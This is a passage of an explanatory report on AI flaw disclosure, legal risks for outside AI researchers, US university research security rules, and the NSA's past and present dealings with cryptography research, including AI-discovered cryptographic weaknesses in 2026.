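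Flaws in AI models are hard to repair because there may be no faulty line of code to correct. A company can block the inputs a researcher reported and still leave many variations that work. A 90-day disclosure deadline then loses much of its purpose, since the company may make no progress toward a full repair in that time.

An attack's severity depends on how people use the model. Bieringer and colleagues give the example of an attack that makes a vision system confuse red and green. This could kill someone in a self-driving car, but at a supermarket checkout it might only mix up red and green apples.

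Some AI flaws fit the usual procedure well enough. If a chatbot shows one customer another customer's records, the company that runs it is responsible, can probably cut off the access, and is unlikely to dispute that the problem is serious. The procedure fits worst when the flaw is in how the model itself behaves.

Bieringer and colleagues propose that organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in batches for developers to use when they next strengthen their models. This would suit a steady stream of similar weaknesses better than a single urgent one. They also suggest reproducing a flaw on a public model, so that other developers can test their own systems without anyone revealing a secret model or its data. This works only if the researchers have correctly identified the cause of the flaw, which is often the hardest part.

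### A report that most companies did not act on

Companies can be slow to fix weaknesses that researchers report to them. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) recounts how Boucher and several colleagues found the same weakness in various commercial language-processing models. They reported it to the companies concerned but received little response, and most of the companies had not fixed it by the time the researchers published an account of the experience.

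The researchers had done their part, but the process stalled when it was time for the companies to confirm the flaw and say what they intended to do. Without an answer, the two sides can't agree on a deadline, and the researchers must either publish a flaw that attackers can still use or leave the products' users unaware of it. Each company could have repaired its own model, but no one was responsible for getting them all to act, and the researchers couldn't force any of them to.

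Finding the right recipients for a flaw report takes work. Many of the AI researchers consulted for *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did not know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels. The paper compared 12 systems for reporting flaws, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and four had no arrangement for coordinating with other organisations.

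Longpre and colleagues therefore built FLARE-AI, a free tool that turns one submission into a standard report and can send it to several developers and public bodies at once. They developed it with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, among others, which should make those companies more willing to receive the reports. Boucher and his colleagues would have had less paperwork with the tool, but companies can still choose not to respond.

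### What companies accept and pay for

Piao and colleagues also examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. About 36 per cent had no channel for reporting flaws, and 18 per cent mentioned AI in their policies. Among companies that develop models, 8 per cent had no channel and 48 per cent mentioned AI. About 40 per cent of all the companies ran a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for valid reports.

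The policies accept reports about some kinds of flaw more often than others. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports about it, and nine of ten accepted reports about model stealing. Only three of eleven accepted reports about jailbreaks, and one of seven accepted reports about false statements by a model.

This pattern partly reflects the companies' own interests, because a stolen model costs its developer money, whereas a harmful answer may hurt somebody else. Companies also give technical reasons: Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all jailbreaks may be impossible, while Meta excludes problems that nobody can reproduce consistently. The commercial and technical explanations are probably both true. Researchers are least likely to be paid for the flaws that fit coordinated disclosure worst, though Google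 and a few others read reports of such flaws through a separate channel.

Payment is less of a problem when companies accept reports of AI flaws. Of the 33 bounty programmes that published their rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for ordinary flaws, nine generally paid more and four paid less.

Most companies were slow to write AI into their policies. The earliest change Piao and colleagues found was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Seven companies made changes in 2023 and at least twenty in 2024. By then both academic research and real incidents had drawn attention to the problem, so the timing can't show which prompted the changes.

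OpenAI vets applicants to its network of outside testers and decides what they work on, and some members may work as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* (2026). In its disclosure policy, Anthropic tells researchers to do only what is needed to prove that a flaw exists. It supports their right to publish but asks them to agree with it on the timing.

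### Legal risk for uninvited researchers

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research to study its models after the Hugging Face attack. Researchers who test a model without an invitation may break the developer's terms of service. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* reports that leading companies' terms prohibited outside research on safety and trustworthiness, which exposed researchers to bans or lawsuits. In July 2023 the companies had promised the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, few had kept the promise almost a year later.

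In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. Researchers without contacts at the large developers have the most to fear. A speaker in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming* said they worried about losing their accounts and hurting their chances of a job at those companies.

US law adds two further risks. The first is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to bring charges under it for good-faith security research, but a researcher can't rely on this policy in court. Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for others, told CyberScoop that the policy also doesn't necessarily cover all AI research. Someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, for example, may not be doing security research.

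The other risk comes from section 1201 of US copyright law, which forbids breaking the digital locks on copyrighted works. The government can grant exemptions for three years at a time, and one already covers security research. In 2024 researchers asked for another for studies of whether AI systems are trustworthy. NTIA, the agency that advises the president on telecommunications, supported them, but Shira Perlmutter, who headed the Copyright Office, recommended refusing. According to Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, she reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms, not from section 1201, and that Congress or another agency might be better placed to help.

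Perlmutter had a point, because an exemption from copyright law would not stop a company from closing a researcher's account. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* warns that researchers who get past encryption for purposes other than security probably still risk breaking the law. The existing exemption for security research looks safe for now, because in October 2026 the Copyright Office proposed to renew every current exemption except one for repairing medical devices. Renewed exemptions will last until October 2030 (U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026)).

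In August 2026 disclose.io, which campaigns for the protection of security researchers, reviewed ten state bills on frontier AI in *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*. Four had become law. None of the bills protects researchers or makes them liable for anything. The group worries that developers with a legal duty to prevent cyberattacks will refuse more requests from legitimate testers, though it concedes that this is an inference. Developers were already refusing such requests before the laws existed, as Hugging Face's investigators discovered.

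Connecticut's law comes closest to what the group wants. It defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond what the owner authorised, so a test with the owner's permission is not an attack. The group also wants each bill to state that developers need not block good-faith research on systems that the user has permission to test. Lawmakers could add this with little effort, and company lawyers could cite it when they approve a researcher's request.

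Companies can protect researchers without waiting for legislation. In January 2026 HackerOne launched a voluntary safe harbour for AI research (SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026)). Companies that join promise not to sue good-faith researchers, and to support them if others bring claims over research the company authorised. The promise can't bind a prosecutor, but it has some legal weight because the hacking law depends on whether the owner authorised the access. Some companies had already made similar promises. Piao and colleagues found a safe-harbour clause in 67 per cent of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI, compared with 18 per cent of the others.

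### Dependence on companies for money and computing power

Even when the law protects their research, academics who want to test a closed model have to buy access or ask for it. METR and Redwood Research used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's model in their inquiry. Mink and colleagues, by contrast, offered their participants $89 each, or less than $2,000 in total. University researchers can therefore afford to study what practitioners do, but they often need a company's help to test the most capable models on a large scale.

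Companies do give that help, as Anthropic did with ExploitGym. *FLARE-AI* has academics and employees of Google and Hugging Face among its authors. Such arrangements give researchers practical knowledge they could not get from published papers. They also give researchers a reason to avoid embarrassing the company if they hope to get free computing time or a job from it. This pressure is hard to measure because it would mostly keep people from starting certain projects.

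A company can also withdraw a closed model in the middle of a study. In June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Fable 5 in response to the US government's order, everyone using it for research lost access for nearly three weeks. A university laboratory can keep a copy of an open-weight model and, with the hardware, repeat its experiments at any time, but its findings may not hold for the closed models that most people use.

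## University research security rules and the defence of open science

Public grants make academics less dependent on AI companies but come with conditions. A US laboratory that takes federal money must tell the government who else supports its staff, train them to recognise covert recruitment, and refuse certain partners. In 2026 members of Congress, the Pentagon and the White House moved to tighten these research security rules, which cover AI along with the other sciences.

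### What threatens universities

In August 2025 the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned university administrators about foreign intelligence services, foreign research organisations, state-backed companies and disgruntled insiders. Its *Protecting Your Institution* lists warning signs including unusually generous foreign programmes whose organisers want nothing in writing, unsolicited gifts and job offers, paid trips to conferences, and requests for access through social media. Honest colleagues also offer one another jobs and conference invitations, so an administrator can rarely identify covert recruitment from the offer alone. American rules therefore depend heavily on researchers disclosing what they have accepted.

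NCSC gives two recent examples, neither of which involved AI. In one, a Chinese government-backed centre offered a US researcher in advanced materials substantial funding in return for sensitive information. In the other, several universities paid fines for not disclosing that researchers with federal grants had affiliations with China.

Criminals are a more ordinary danger. In June 2020 the University of California, San Francisco paid about $1.14 million to a ransomware gang that had encrypted servers at its medical school. A month earlier, operators shut down several European supercomputers, including ARCHER, the British national machine in Edinburgh, because of intrusions. AI laboratories often train models on shared computers like these. People from many institutions hold accounts on them, so one careless user can expose everyone's work. But nobody has shown that either group of attackers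 was seeking AI research.

The best-documented theft of AI secrets, by Linwei Ding, took place at a company. Congress's evidence about AI in universities consists mostly of joint papers with Chinese institutions that have military links. Such papers are evidence of a relationship, and perhaps of a transfer of skills, but their results are public.

### The fundamental research exemption

Under US export law, a person who reveals controlled technology to a foreign national has exported it, even if both are in the same American laboratory. Lawyers call this a deemed export. Without an exemption, a professor might need a government licence to explain certain techniques to a doctoral student from China.

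The fundamental research exemption goes back to National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan issued in 1985 and which is still in force. According to *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, the directive holds that the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that if national security requires control, the government should classify the work. The directive treats the openness of American universities as a strategic advantage.

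The current export regulations exempt technology that arises from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. The research must be of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons.

A laboratory that studies why image classifiers fail and publishes everything meets these conditions. It could lose the exemption if a company paid for the study and gained the right to veto publication. The exemption covers only what the research produces. If a developer lends the laboratory an unreleased model under a nondisclosure agreement, the ordinary export rules still apply to the model and to any confidential information the developer shares about it.

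### How the rules reach universities

Federal agencies can set conditions on the grants that most large American university laboratories need, although no security agency runs the universities or can order a professor to end a lawful collaboration.

The main policy is National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which President Trump issued in January 2021, in the last week of his first term. It directed agencies to protect government-funded research from foreign interference, and the Biden administration kept it. Under guidance from 2022 and 2024, any university that receives more than $50 million a year in federal research money must run a research security programme covering cybersecurity, foreign travel, staff training and export controls.

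Congress turned parts of this policy into law. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires grant applicants to take security training and bars them from "malign foreign talent recruitment programs", in which countries of concern offer researchers money or posts on improper terms, such as having to hand over intellectual property. The annual defence acts require applicants to all federal research agencies to disclose their funding, and restrict whom Pentagon-funded researchers may work with. Congress can tighten these rules in each year's act.

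The Association of American Universities, which represents leading research universities, tracks these requirements in *Actions Taken to Address Foreign Security Threats, Undue Foreign Interference* (2026). In February 2026, five years after NSPM-33, universities were still waiting for agencies to implement the certification of research security programmes. The training and disclosure requirements had advanced much further.

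Universities do most of the enforcement themselves, because they have to certify that they comply. Mayer Brown warns that a false certification can expose a university to claims under the False Claims Act, which lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. The FBI's regional offices have had academic liaison officers since 2019, but these officers advise universities and do not supervise them.

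### What an AI laboratory must disclose, train for and refuse

An imaginary AI laboratory at a large university is applying to the National Science Foundation (NSF), a major federal funder of university research, and also hopes to win a Pentagon grant. Its director supervises a Chinese doctoral student and writes papers with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. China's Pearl River Talent Program has offered the director a part-time post, and a Chinese company wants to give the laboratory $60,000.

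| Step | Rule | What it means for this laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| **Train** | Senior staff must complete security training in the 12 months before they apply | The director takes an online course |
| **Disclose** | Applicants list their posts and all funding or in-kind support, domestic and foreign | The director lists any post or support in China, even if unpaid |
| **Certify** | Applicants declare that they belong to no malign talent programme | The director turns down the Pearl River post |
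| **Report gifts** | The university reports support of $50,000 or more from countries of concern to the NSF, and foreign gifts and contracts above $250,000 to the Education Department | The $60,000 goes in the first report but not the second |
| **Screen partners** | Pentagon money may not pay for fundamental research with a listed institution or its equipment | The colleague in Shanghai can't take part in the Pentagon project |
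| **Check exports** | Foreign nationals may need a licence for controlled technology outside the exemption | The student can work on publishable research but may need a licence for a partner's confidential technology |

The NSF grant does not in itself rule out joint papers with the colleague in Shanghai. The director might end the collaboration anyway, because the Pentagon warns that working with anyone at a listed institution may affect a researcher's eligibility for federal funding in general.

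The agencies now use the same disclosure forms, but their training rules still differ. The NSF requires training for senior and key personnel, and the Department of Agriculture requires it for every employee who works on an award. NASA's rule covers some co-investigators only if they spend at least 10 per cent of their time on the award. Large universities can hire staff to track these differences, but small ones have to ask their researchers to do it.

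All these steps rely on people telling the truth, as Google's rules on outside work did in the Ding case. A signed form makes a dishonest researcher easier to punish, since prosecutors can prove a false statement without proving espionage. But it also allows them to prosecute an innocent mistake.

### The House committee's letter on SECURE

In July 2024, the NSF launched SECURE, a five-year, $67 million programme to help universities with research security. The University of Washington leads it and receives $50 million, and Texas A&M University receives the other $17 million. SECURE shares reports on risks and offers training, including a course that all five agencies with a training requirement accept.

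On 10 March 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026), asked the NSF to pause the programme and review the universities involved. He objected that academics at both universities had been publishing with Chinese defence institutions while their colleagues designed safeguards against such ties. He suggested turning SECURE into a national research security centre and asked whether the NSF would forbid grant holders from using its money to work with any institution on a public US government list.

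Moolenaar cited 13 joint papers from 2023 to 2025, at least two of them about AI. University of Washington academics wrote one with the Beijing Institute of Technology on AI for self-driving vehicles, and another with Beihang University on how connected vehicles combine what they perceive. Both Chinese universities belong to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group with close ties to China's military.

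Some of the other research was less military than Moolenaar's descriptions suggest. He linked one paper to a Chinese army unit that appears to work on AI and combat planning, but according to the title in his footnote, the paper is about imaging during a procedure to open blocked coronary arteries. He discussed a paper on ceramics alongside hypersonic vehicles and armour-piercing weapons, but its title mentions a "dental application". A paper on GPS data, written with the Chinese military's leading research university, modelled the routes that truck drivers choose.

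Who the partners are still matters, because a military laboratory that gets to know an American academic through work on dental ceramics may later ask about something more sensitive. Moolenaar did not show that anyone had stolen AI research, but he counted almost 100 publications since 2011 that one Washington professor wrote with researchers at defence-linked universities. He also identified two papers that may have broken the Wolf Amendment, a law that bars NASA from funding bilateral work with China.

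His complaint about conflicts of interest is more persuasive than his list of papers. A university that benefits from Chinese partnerships has some reason to define "risky" narrowly. A government-run centre would not have that problem, but academics might be less willing to ask it for advice if they feared that a question could start an investigation.

### The Pentagon's enlarged list

The Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, publishes a list of foreign institutions that it considers a risk to the research it funds. The list is known as the 1286 list, after a section of the defence act for 2019. On 23 July 2026 the department released an edition with 130 institutions in China, Russia and Iran. More than 25 were new, according to the University of Illinois.

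The additions extended the list well beyond military academies. They included Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Shandong, three of China's most prominent civilian research universities according to Kharon, a company that sells risk data. They also included the Chinese Academy of Sciences and selected affiliates, such as its Institute of Computing Technology. Peking University is not on the list, and Tsinghua University appears only through a centre for security policy, although both are among China's leading universities for AI.

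Earlier editions of the lists served mainly as a warning. According to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, the department has been unable to fund fundamental research involving a listed institution since fiscal 2026. The department says it has confirmed that each listed institution engages in activities that make US-funded research more likely to be misappropriated. It publishes the institutions' names and countries but not its evidence, so a professor who has worked with a group at Fudan for years can't tell whether the concern is about that group or another part of the university.

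The Pentagon also ordered some universities to audit their foreign collaborations, assess whether these exposed sensitive research, and end problematic partnerships where appropriate. The universities had to report by 31 August to remain eligible for future federal research funding, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). DefenseScoop describes the audits as the latest move in a years-long effort.

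Universities tend to go further than the law requires. The statutory ban covers only Pentagon money, but the University of Illinois told its researchers to use "extreme caution" with both formal and informal collaborations. Philip Altbach, a scholar of higher education quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’*, argued that losing research ties with China hurts the United States more as Chinese research improves.

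### The proposed White House grant rule

On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed to rewrite the rules for all federal grants. One provision would stop grant holders from using federal funds for any collaboration with a "covered" foreign country or entity. Covered countries include US-designated foreign adversaries, such as China, and countries under sanctions or national security restrictions. The ban would extend to travel and overheads, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Congress could authorise exceptions by statute, and an agency head could grant them if the work posed no security risk and served the national interest.

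Other parts of the proposal would affect even AI laboratories with no foreign partners. Senior political appointees would review grants before agencies awarded them, and would treat scientific reviewers' judgement as advisory. Researchers would need approval to spend grant money on publication or on conferences, which AI researchers depend on heavily to publish and recruit.

OMB presents the collaboration ban as a uniform standard and cites the Wolf Amendment as a precedent. *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* (Zhang, 2026) explains that the amendment covers only bilateral cooperation with China, while the proposed rule would also cover multinational projects. A single Chinese participant could force American grant holders to leave a large consortium. Cole Donovan, a former White House and State Department official who now works for the campaign group Stand Up for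 Science, told Zhang that the restrictions might also reach some allies, because the United States had limited chip exports to 17 EU countries.

Stand Up for Science also fears that the rule would disqualify federally funded research from the fundamental research exemption. The group argues that the exemption requires researchers not to have accepted restrictions for national security reasons, and that the new grant terms would impose such restrictions. This is a serious possibility, though the government could reply that a ban on certain partners doesn't restrict what researchers may publish. If the group is right, the rule could have the side effect of requiring export licences for work that any foreign student can now join.

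The universities' main legal objection is about OMB's authority. AAU (2026) argues that Congress gave the office power over financial management, not over which scholars may work together. The comparison with the Wolf Amendment supports this argument, because Congress passed that law itself.

The proposal drew nearly 500,000 public comments. The Washington Post analysed 50,000 of them and found about 88 per cent negative, according to *Proposed US rule barring China science collaboration sparks outcry from US scientists* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Campaign groups had encouraged people to write, so the share isn't a measure of public opinion. Both parties in Congress responded by adding a pause on the proposal to a temporary spending law, which the Senate passed by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48. President Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit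 Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026).

In early December 2026 the rule was still a proposal. The pause prevents OMB from finalising it, or anything substantially similar, until 11 December. Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up* reports that Senator Susan Collins, a Republican, and some House Democrats supported an extension, but Congress had not agreed on one. If the pause lapses, OMB may publish a final rule once it finishes reviewing the comments, though the rule generally could not take effect for at least another 30 days.

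The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which opposes the proposed OMB grants rule, reports in *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026) that several agencies were writing parts of it into their own policies even though the rule was not final. The NSF instead removed from its draft guidance the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal.

### The case for restricting collaboration

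Supporters of tighter rules argue that scientific openness is not reciprocal. American universities publish their results and admit foreign researchers, while China controls what its own researchers may share. Its policy of "military-civil fusion" aims to make civilian research available to the military. Merton's ideal of common ownership assumes that everyone contributes, and Moolenaar argues that China's government exploits American openness without returning it.

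In 2018 Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute estimated that the Chinese military had sent more than 2,500 scientists and engineers to study or work abroad since 2007. He found that some had hidden their military affiliation, so their hosts could not assess the risk.

American public money has also supported joint work with weapons institutions. In February 2026 Moolenaar and Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who, according to House investigators, held a post at a Beijing centre belonging to China's nuclear weapons complex. Mayer Brown reports that the professor had about 58 joint publications acknowledging support from the US Energy Department, 31 of them with that centre. It is reasonable to ask why American taxpayers should help such a centre train its staff, even if the Energy Department had good scientific reasons to fund the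 work.

Opponents reply that a ban on co-authorship can't keep published research away from China, since anyone can read the paper. That is true of the results, but people who work together also learn which experiments failed and how to run the equipment. RAND's researchers noted that in AI a short conversation can be enough to pass on a valuable technique. Collaboration therefore gives a partner more than the paper does, and earlier. How much this matters depends on the subject. Restrictions are probably justified for work on military drones, but hardly for a study of marine fog.

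### The case for openness and the record of the China Initiative

Defenders of openness argue first that American AI research depends on Chinese talent. MacroPolo, a think tank that tracked the careers of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, found that 38 per cent of the top AI researchers at US institutions in 2022 had taken their first degrees in China, and 37 per cent in the United States. The United States could therefore lose more AI expertise than it protects if its policies drive away Chinese researchers, some of whom would take their knowledge to China.

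The United States has already tried a stricter approach. The Department of Justice launched the China Initiative in November 2018 to pursue economic espionage, but prosecutors increasingly charged academics with failing to disclose Chinese posts or funding. MIT Technology Review examined 77 cases in December 2021 and found that nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage and about a quarter had been convicted. Some of the others had not been convicted because their cases were unfinished or because they were accused hackers in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

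The cases against academics often fell apart:

| Academic | Accusation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Gang Chen, MIT** | Hid Chinese ties from the Energy Department | Prosecutors dropped the case in January 2022 |
| **Anming Hu, University of Tennessee** | Hid a post at a Chinese university from NASA | A jury deadlocked, and the judge acquitted him in September 2021 |
| **Franklin Tao, University of Kansas** | Hid a post at a Chinese university | A jury convicted him on four counts, but the trial judge and an appeals court overturned them all by July 2024 |
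| **Charles Lieber, Harvard** | Lied about his part in the Thousand Talents Plan and hid income | A jury convicted him in December 2021 |

None of the four worked mainly on AI, and prosecutors did not charge any of them with spying. Lieber's conviction shows that some academics did lie about Chinese money. Prosecutors dropped the case against Chen after officials indicated that he had not been required to disclose the ties in question, which suggests the prosecutors had misunderstood the government's own form.

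The department ended the initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had found no evidence of bias in the decisions to prosecute, but accepted that the initiative had created a harmful perception that the government treated people with ties to China differently. In 2024 the House voted to create a successor, but the bill did not become law.

Researchers who were never charged felt the effects too. In *Caught in the crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 US academics of Chinese descent. They found that 72 per cent did not feel safe as researchers and 61 per cent had considered leaving the country. The most worried people may have been the most likely to respond, and many who think about leaving will stay. But even a much smaller loss would damage a field that relies so heavily on them.

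This record is a stronger argument against vague rules and criminal charges than against disclosure itself. If the agencies had already had common forms with clear instructions, Chen and the prosecutors would both have known exactly what he had to list. Bans on named military laboratories also do less harm than bans on whole countries, because academics can check a partner in advance and nobody becomes a suspect because of nationality alone. OMB's proposal would make the rules broader and less clear by covering entire countries and leaving exceptions to officials' discretion.

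### How other democracies protect research

Britain relies more on advice. Its security agencies publish guidance called Trusted Research, and since 2021 a government team has advised universities on individual collaborations. But the state controls entry to some fields through the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires many foreign students and researchers to get clearance before they work on sensitive technologies. Nationals of the EU, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt. The scheme gives universities an official decision on people they could not vet themselves, but it treats applicants differently depending on their nationality.

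Canada has a firmer but narrower rule. Since May 2024 its federal granting agencies have refused to fund a project if it aims to advance a listed sensitive technology, such as AI, and any of its researchers is affiliated with, or supported by, a listed foreign institution. A Canadian could therefore still get a grant to study marine fog with a listed Chinese university. A similar test in the United States would cover most of the AI collaborations that worry Moolenaar but not the dental ceramics research.

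Member states control most university policy, so the European Union can't impose a single system. In May 2024 their governments adopted a non-binding recommendation that universities assess the risk of each partnership. It doesn't single out any country, which avoids offending China or stigmatising its citizens but leaves small universities to judge for themselves which partners are dangerous. The EU has more direct power over its own research programme, where it can exclude non-EU countries from sensitive projects.

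Japan changed its definition of a deemed export in 2022. Before then, universities could freely share controlled technology with foreigners who had lived in Japan for six months or worked for a Japanese employer. They now need a licence if the recipient is under strong foreign influence, for example because a foreign government employs the person or provides at least a quarter of their income. The test also applies to Japanese citizens, so it covers a Japanese professor with a large Chinese state salary but may not cover a Chinese student who supports herself.

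## The NSA and AI cryptography research, and the precedent of the 1970s

In July 1977, an employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned an engineering society that publishing papers on cryptography might break arms export law. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects the US government's own, so it has reasons both to strengthen encryption and to keep other people's weak. In 2026, the NSA reportedly asked AI companies to pause research on breaking codes.

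### Export law and secrecy orders, 1977 and 1978

Until the 1970s governments did nearly all advanced work on cryptography. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over an open line. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, in which anyone can encrypt a message with the recipient's published key, but only the recipient's private key can decrypt it. Businesses and foreign governments could now get encryption that the NSA might be unable to read.

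On 7 July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this work and was about to hold an international symposium at Cornell University. The arms regulations covered technical data on cryptography, and Meyer argued that publishing a paper or presenting it to foreigners could therefore count as an unlicensed export. He did not mention that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had written on his own initiative, and the Senate intelligence committee later accepted this.

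The letter changed researchers' behaviour although it had no legal force. Thousands of people had asked MIT for the RSA paper, and the researchers stopped sending copies until lawyers cleared it. Hellman presented the work of two younger colleagues, Ralph Merkle and Stephen Pohlig, at Cornell that October because Stanford's lawyers thought the university could more easily defend a tenured professor. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the president's science adviser that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, did not allow the government to make private scientists get a licence before sharing cryptographic ideas.

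The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave officials a stronger power, which lets them forbid inventors to disclose the contents of their own patent applications, on pain of up to two years in prison. In April 1978 the Patent Office issued such orders, at the NSA's request, to George Davida of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee for an encryption device and to Carl Nicolai's group in Seattle for an inexpensive voice scrambler. Davida's university protested and newspapers took up both cases. The government lifted the order against Davida in June and the one against Nicolai's group in October. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, said the Davida order had been a mistake.

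### The voluntary review plan of 1981

Inman still wanted to see sensitive papers before publication, and he proposed talks with the academics. In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel, Daniel Schwartz. The group considered making review a legal requirement, but in February 1981 it recommended a voluntary system.

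Under the plan, the NSA would tell researchers which topics concerned it and define them as narrowly as possible. Authors would send the agency their manuscripts on those topics. The agency would reply promptly, ask for changes or delay if it saw a danger, and give as much of its reasoning as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from names nominated by the National Academy of Sciences. The committee could only advise, and the author would remain free to publish.

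Davida was the only member to dissent. In a minority report he argued that the NSA had not shown that academic papers harmed its work, and that restraint would weaken the encryption that businesses and citizens needed for privacy. He also thought that no one could clearly separate cryptography from computer science and number theory, because they share much of their mathematics. In his view, a voluntary system could make researchers avoid the subject, or become a first step towards a compulsory one.

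Some authors submitted papers, but the system had no penalty for those who did not. Academic cryptography also grew quickly, much of it outside the United States. The system worked best on organisations that depended on the government. In 1989 Xerox submitted a paper by Merkle, who by then worked there, and the NSA asked the company not to publish it. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed. A reviewer then passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

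Inman's attempt to extend the idea also failed. In January 1982, by then deputy director of the CIA, he suggested that scientists in other fields accept similar reviews. A National Academy of Sciences panel examined the issue that year and largely favored openness. Its report led to Reagan's directive of 1985.

### HAWK, a weakness that Anthropic could publish

AI companies entered the field publicly on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two results that researchers obtained with Claude Mythos Preview. The first was an attack on HAWK, a scheme for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. HAWK was a candidate for the US government's post-quantum standards, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is developing to withstand future quantum computers. The second was a faster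 attack on a seven-round version of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, which usually has ten rounds of scrambling.

The model needed about 60 hours for the HAWK attack, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. Anthropic put the usage cost at about $100,000 and said the attack effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Cryptographers measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a scheme from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work by a factor of 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion.

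HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, after it had survived two years of expert review. They could act quickly because they controlled the design and nobody had deployed it. Outsiders could also check the result easily. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that anyone can run code for a full attack and see whether it recovers keys. A modest speed-up like the one against AES is harder to verify. It may need a computer-checked proof, and experts still have to judge whether it proves the right statement.

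Green, quoted in Willison (2026), welcomed the timing because engineers were already replacing older encryption with post-quantum systems, so an attack found now could remove a weak design before anyone relied on it.

### Findings that the companies kept private

The next discoveries concerned encryption already in use. No small group of designers could withdraw it, and coordinated disclosure works poorly when millions of systems share a mathematical flaw. The companies reported the findings to the US government and kept the details secret.

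| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Summer** | Frontier developers and officials begin private talks | Unnamed sources |
| **October** | Anthropic pauses its cryptography research | One unnamed source |
| **November** | Google's cryptography research comes almost to a standstill | Two unnamed sources |
| **2 December** | The NSA issues its warning and guidance | Official documents |
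| **3 December** | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked for a pause | Unnamed sources |
| **5 December** | Anthropic and OpenAI describe their findings in general terms | Joint company statement |
| **6 December** | Reuters reports that the NSA has proposed rules for future research | Two unnamed sources |
| **8 December** | The NSA denies that it is slowing technology | Statement to Axios |

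The most direct account of the discoveries is a joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so they have always existed. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

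Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were strengthening safeguards on commercial and internal models to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Both companies had planned to finish upgrading their own encryption several years from now, but moved the date to the first half of 2027.

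Many people confused these findings with separate papers that Anthropic published on 30 November about lattices, the mathematics behind several post-quantum schemes. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, writes that outside cryptographers found the lattice papers interesting but did not consider them a threat to cryptography in use.

### The public warning of 2 December

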